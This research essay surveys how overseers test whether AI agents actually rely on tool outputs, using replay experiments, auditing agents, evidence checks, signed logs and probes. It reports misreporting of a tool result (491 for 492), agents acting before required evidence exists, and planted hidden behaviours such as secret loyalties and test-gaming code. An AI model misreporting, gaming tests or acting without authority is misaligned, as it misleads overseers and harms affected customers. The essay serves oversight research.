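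Some researchers turn logs into graphs that link each step to the earlier steps it depended on. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), the graphs show these dependencies, whereas logs show what happened. But someone has to work out the links, which Zhao sorts into those observed in the log, those declared through extra logging, and those inferred from an assumption. Even an observed link shows only that two steps used the same resource, such as a database row. *AgentTrails* (2026), which reconstructs such graphs from logs, acknowledges that no benchmark yet exists for checking their accuracy.

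Zhao also tested whether the links helped predict which runs would fail. In six collections of agent runs, Zhao compared the recovered graphs with altered copies in which each step depended on the same number of earlier steps, but not the same ones. On average, the recovered graphs predicted failure no better than the altered copies. The test could have missed a real difference, because two of the four measurements taken from each graph stay the same when the links are changed in this way.

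### Two agents with the same log

Suppose a user asks two agents for 48 × 37. Each calls a calculator, receives 1,776 and answers 1,776, so their logs are identical. Agent A copied the number from the tool, but Agent B had already worked out the product while reading the question and would have given the same answer without the calculator. In a real case, Claude Opus 4.6 had also worked out its answer while reading the question, before it misreported a tool's 492 as 491.

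An overseer can tell them apart by replaying both runs up to the calculator's response and changing that response to 1,786. Agent A now answers 1,786 and Agent B still answers 1,776, so only Agent A's answer depended on the tool.

One replay is not enough, because a language model's output is usually partly random. Suppose that on a harder question, an agent changes its answer in 6 of 20 replays with an altered result and in 5 of 20 with the original result. The alteration has then made almost no difference.

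*ReplayRCA* (2026) includes a control of this kind. It restores a run to a chosen step, replaces the agent's action there and lets the agent continue. As a placebo, it also replays the agent's original action at the same step. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) instead deletes one document from a list of ten search results, replays the run from that point, and attributes any change in the agent's behavior to the deletion. That attribution is justified only if the agent would have behaved exactly as before in a replay with the document still in the list.

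Agent B may have kept its answer because it ignored the calculator, or because it compared 1,786 with its own answer and rejected it. In the second case, it might still accept a correct result when its own arithmetic was wrong. An overseer could test for this by choosing questions that an agent gets wrong without the calculator and checking whether a correct result changes its answer.

For 48 × 37, the overseer may not need to know whether the agent's answer depended on the calculator. An answer that matches a reliable calculator is almost certainly right, whichever agent gave it. Dependence matters more when the calculator might be wrong next time, or when the tool returns a long report or a picture that an overseer can't simply compare with the answer.

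### Changing what the tool returns

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, tested dependence in six open models that answer questions about pictures. The models can ask a tool to crop and enlarge part of a picture. In one experiment, the researchers replaced every crop with one of the same shape from elsewhere in the picture. The table shows accuracy for five of the models on V*, a test of fine visual detail.

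| Model | No tool | Requested crops | Wrong crops | Reached the call limit with wrong crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |

DeepEyes did as well with the wrong crops as with the ones it had requested, so its calls are poor evidence of where its answers came from. Mini-o3 did far worse with the wrong crops, but the drop is not a clean measure of its dependence on crop content, because Mini-o3 and the Qwen model often detected that a crop did not match their request and kept calling the tool until they ran out of calls. When Wang and colleagues made the models answer at the limit, accuracy remained well below normal, so missing answers explained only part of the drop.

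The researchers also changed a single crop while keeping everything before it fixed. They measured the gap g between the probability a model gave to the correct option and the probability it gave to the most likely wrong one. The contribution of the crop's content is

g(requested crop) − g(wrong crop)

For DeepEyes, the requested crop widened the gap by an average of 0.41, and a crop from the wrong place widened it by 0.36. The crop's content therefore accounted for only 0.05 of the 0.41. Calling the tool was enough by itself to make the model more confident in the correct option, so the wider gap is not strong evidence that the model used the crop.

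Wang and colleagues put 35% to 73% of runs on V*, depending on the model, in a category called "Calling Without Looking". The name is unfair to some of these runs, because the model already favoured the correct option by more than 0.95 before its first call, and even a perfect crop could hardly have helped. A model that checks an answer it is nearly sure of may be wasting effort, but it is not necessarily ignoring the result. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) similarly found that most tool calls came on questions that a model without tools also answered correctly.

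A developer can sometimes guarantee that a decision depends on a tool's output by letting the tool make the decision. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) found that a model's response to edited intermediate steps depended partly on whether the original input offered another route to the answer. The paper then tested a setup in which the model passed its intermediate judgements to a tool that applied the decision rule, and the tool's output counted as the decision. The model could no longer ignore the result, although it could still pass the wrong judgements to the tool. An overseer can check for that by comparing the model's intermediate judgements with what it passed to the tool. This setup suits a fixed rule, such as an eligibility test, much better than an open-ended search.

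### Agents that investigate other models

Overseers increasingly use agents to examine other models, and these agents have to decide how far to rely on their own tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an investigating agent could find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The behaviours included flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests, and scepticism about laws to regulate AI. The main experiment used 56 target models based on Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two methods of training the behaviour in, and two methods of training the model not to admit it.

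The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target model, and in most set-ups it also had one extra kind of tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a judge model counted the run as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran each combination of target and tools 16 times. The table shows some of the 13 set-ups.

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
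|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the target's reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

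The helper wrote a large, varied set of prompts, ran them on the target and returned all the responses. Without this help, the techniques did not improve on ordinary chat.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools separately. In one test, they ran each tool on fixed inputs and had Haiku make its ten guesses from the output alone. In another, a model that knew the hidden behaviour judged whether the output contained strong evidence of it. Tools that did well in these tests often failed to help the investigator. The researchers call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and suggest three explanations.

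Investigators often underused good tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, they never called it. When they used the tool for setting the first words of the target's reply, they often supplied words that the target would probably have produced anyway.

Noisy tools could also distract investigators. Those that read the summaries of test conversations questioned the target about a third as often as those with only chat. In half of these runs, they used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which chat-only investigators almost never raised. The summaries did help investigators find one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, which they found in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But they found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. Targets steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have,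 and the investigators followed these false leads.

Even when investigators had relevant evidence, they did not always reach the right hypothesis. One target secretly wrote code that only returned the answers its tests expected. A tool that reads internal activity showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Despite this useful clue, the investigators asked general questions about puzzles and coding. In another case, the summaries described a target that became steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, and investigators mistook this for sycophancy.

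The comparison between the separate tests and the investigations measures more than reliance, because researchers had chosen the inputs in the separate tests, whereas investigators usually had to decide what to try. Haiku is also a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve. Still, an overseer cannot tell from the log of an investigation whether the investigator understood its evidence, because the same call to the same tool could precede a correct diagnosis or a wrong one.

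#### Copying or disregarding a tool's verdict

A reviewer that repeats its tool's verdict adds no judgement to it. Suppose an overseer has 100 transcripts, 10 of which contain misconduct. A tool flags 8 of those 10 and 9 of the other 90, so about 47% of its flags are correct. A reviewer that reads the transcripts independently flags 7 of the 10 and 9 of the other 90. If their errors are unrelated, about 86% of the transcripts that both flag contain misconduct. If the reviewer copies the tool instead, the figure is still 47%, and an overseer who thought the reviewer was independent would be far too confident in the shared flags.

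A reviewer that disregards the tool, by contrast, misses 3 of the 10 bad transcripts. The tool would have flagged at least 2 of those 3 on average.

The overseer can test for both problems by showing the reviewer the same transcripts with the tool's verdict reversed. A reviewer that copies the tool will always change its verdict, and one that ignores the tool never will. A reviewer that weighs the evidence should change its verdict mainly where the transcript is ambiguous.

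### Acting without the decisive record

An agent that takes actions can do harm before anyone reads its answer. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents gather the evidence an action requires before they take it. Suppose a customer asks for a refund of charge C2. The agent must first establish that C2 is a duplicate, that it is eligible for a refund, and that the amount is right. Looking up a different charge, C1, does not support the refund, even if both charges are for the same amount.

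The benchmark has 656 cases in areas such as customer service, healthcare and finance. A program, rather than a model, checks each run against the evidence the task requires. Lin and colleagues tested five models, each with two harnesses, which are the programs that connect a model to its tools. In tasks that called for a single action, agents acted before the evidence was complete in 37% to 67% of the runs in which they acted. When agents waited for the evidence, nine of the ten model-harness pairs succeeded at least 93% of the time.

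The agents' judgements about proposed actions were a poor guide to how they acted themselves. In three configurations tested on the same cases, the agents were right at least 95% of the time when asked whether to allow, block or defer a given action, but succeeded at most 52% of the time when they had to gather the evidence and act.

The researchers then removed one decisive record from 43 single-action cases and tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash. The agents acted less often than before, by 37 to 45 percentage points, but they still acted in 66 of 129 runs. In 65 of these 66, the agent had called the tool that should have returned the missing record. An overseer who checked only whether the agent had consulted the right tool would have found almost nothing wrong. (The call may sometimes have come after the action, so the count does not prove that the agents saw the gap and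 went ahead anyway.)

Agents were more responsive to contradictory evidence. For 22 cases, the researchers made a version whose record violated a condition of the action, and the action rate fell by 55 to 70 points. Agents also became more cautious when the requester said that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory, acting in only 22 of 129 runs. Lin and colleagues interpret this caution as a response to a conflict between the claim and the evidence, but they did not test the cause.

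#### Support and reliance

Lin and colleagues distinguish observable support from internal reliance. An action has observable support if the agent obtained all the required evidence before acting. An overseer can confirm this from a log, but can't tell from the log whether the model relied on that evidence when it chose the action.

For many purposes, support is the more useful standard because software can enforce it. A company could block every refund until the log contains a record showing that the charge is eligible. This rule would work even if the agent ignored the record. If the software checked only that the agent had opened the record, an agent that always issued refunds would pass. The company could detect such an agent by removing or altering the record and checking whether the agent still issued the refund.

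### Testing an explanation by experiment

An overseer could also ask the agent why it gave an answer. The reply may leave out doubts that the agent expressed in its reasoning, and it may be wrong about what caused the answer. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judge explanations by whether they predict what the model would do if its input changed.

Gemma 3 27B described a short program containing a function called "randomNum(max, min)". It wrote that the inputs 10 and 2 would produce numbers from 2 to 9, but they produce numbers from 2 to 11. The proposed explanation was that the names "max" and "min" caused the error. If so, neutral names should prevent it. Gemma made the error in 26 of 30 responses with the original names and in 1 of 30 with the names "a" and "b".

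Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such investigations to test three tools that describe a model's internal activity. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and predicted whether an edit would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions over the transcript alone. They did influence the predictions, sometimes for the better, but misleading or unhelpful output cancelled the gains. One tool's descriptions mentioned many of the relevant ideas, but explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

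Similar tools have helped investigators find planted behaviours. In AuditBench, one of them raised the detection of one target model's hidden scepticism about AI laws from 1 run in 16 to 14 in 16. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that training a behaviour into a model leaves unusual traces that stand out because they are unrelated to the current prompt. When a behaviour arises naturally, its cause is often an ordinary detail of the prompt, and it is hard to tell which detail mattered.

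The researchers also trained models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. The models improved substantially, including on kinds of prompts they had not been trained on. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the original model's behaviour equally well. The improvement is therefore not evidence that a model has special access to the causes of its own answers.

The same approach could apply to tool results, although these experiments edited prompts. An overseer could ask Agent B whether its answer would have changed if the calculator had returned 1,786, then check that prediction by replaying the run with that result.

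### Better records and earlier warnings

All of these checks require a good record of what the tool returned. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five things an auditor must be able to establish: what the agent did, in what context, whether it followed the relevant policy, who or what was responsible, and whether the record is trustworthy. A log might show that an agent called a database but omit the query and the returned data. If a policy depends on a missing field, the auditor can't tell from the other entries whether the agent complied. The log should keep the tool's exact output, since otherwise nobody can check the agent's account of it.

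Keeping such records need not slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues describe a program that inspects each call before it runs and stores a digitally signed record, linked to the previous one so that later changes can be detected. The program added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes seconds to respond. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. All of this evidence comes from tools the group built itself, and the group has not yet demonstrated a complete audit of a working system.

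Nian and colleagues also propose an "Auditability Card", on which developers would answer a question about each of the five requirements and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing. An overseer could then see what the record covers before anything goes wrong. But even a perfect, signed record of a call and its result does not show that the answer depended on the result.

Internal probes offer a different kind of evidence. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained classifiers to predict, from a model's internal activity just before each step, whether the step required a tool. The classifiers were right 75.3% of the time for GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% for Gemma 3 27B. In a replay of a set of tasks, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool in 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about three-quarters of these omissions. It also raised many false alarms, predicting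 that a tool was needed in 225 of 966 test steps where it was not.

Removing the features that mattered most to the probe often changed its prediction for GPT-OSS, but Tatsat and Shater did not test whether removing them also changed the agent's decision. Their probes run before the tool returns anything, so they cannot show whether the agent uses the result. Replays with altered results show which answers depended on the tool, and could provide the examples needed to train a probe to detect this.

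### Rare faults and capable models

Researchers planted the faults in most of these experiments, and faults may be rarer or more obvious in ordinary use. One monitor flagged fewer than 1% of recorded responses from public tools. An agent that copied every result from tools like these would usually be right, and assuming that its answers were based on those results would seldom cause an overseer harm.

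How reassuring this is depends on the volume and the stakes. Suppose 0.5% of tool results are wrong and an agent adopts half of the wrong ones without noticing. Tool errors would then make only 1 answer in 400 wrong. That may be fine for a draft that someone will read, but an agent that issues 10,000 refunds a day would get 25 of them wrong.

Capable models can weigh reliability very well, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when its prompt stated how reliable its partners were. This suggests that some poor decisions happen because the agent doesn't know how reliable a tool is, which an overseer could measure and tell it. But in ordinary use, an agent would also have to notice when a tool stopped performing as described.

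Overseers can estimate how often an agent's reliance on tools is misplaced by replaying a random sample of its runs with altered tool results. If they replay 300 runs and find no case of misplaced reliance, they can be 95% confident that the rate for that kind of run and alteration is below about 1%. They must be able to restore each run without repeating its real effects, such as sending an email or issuing a refund. A new model, tool or set of instructions would require a new sample.
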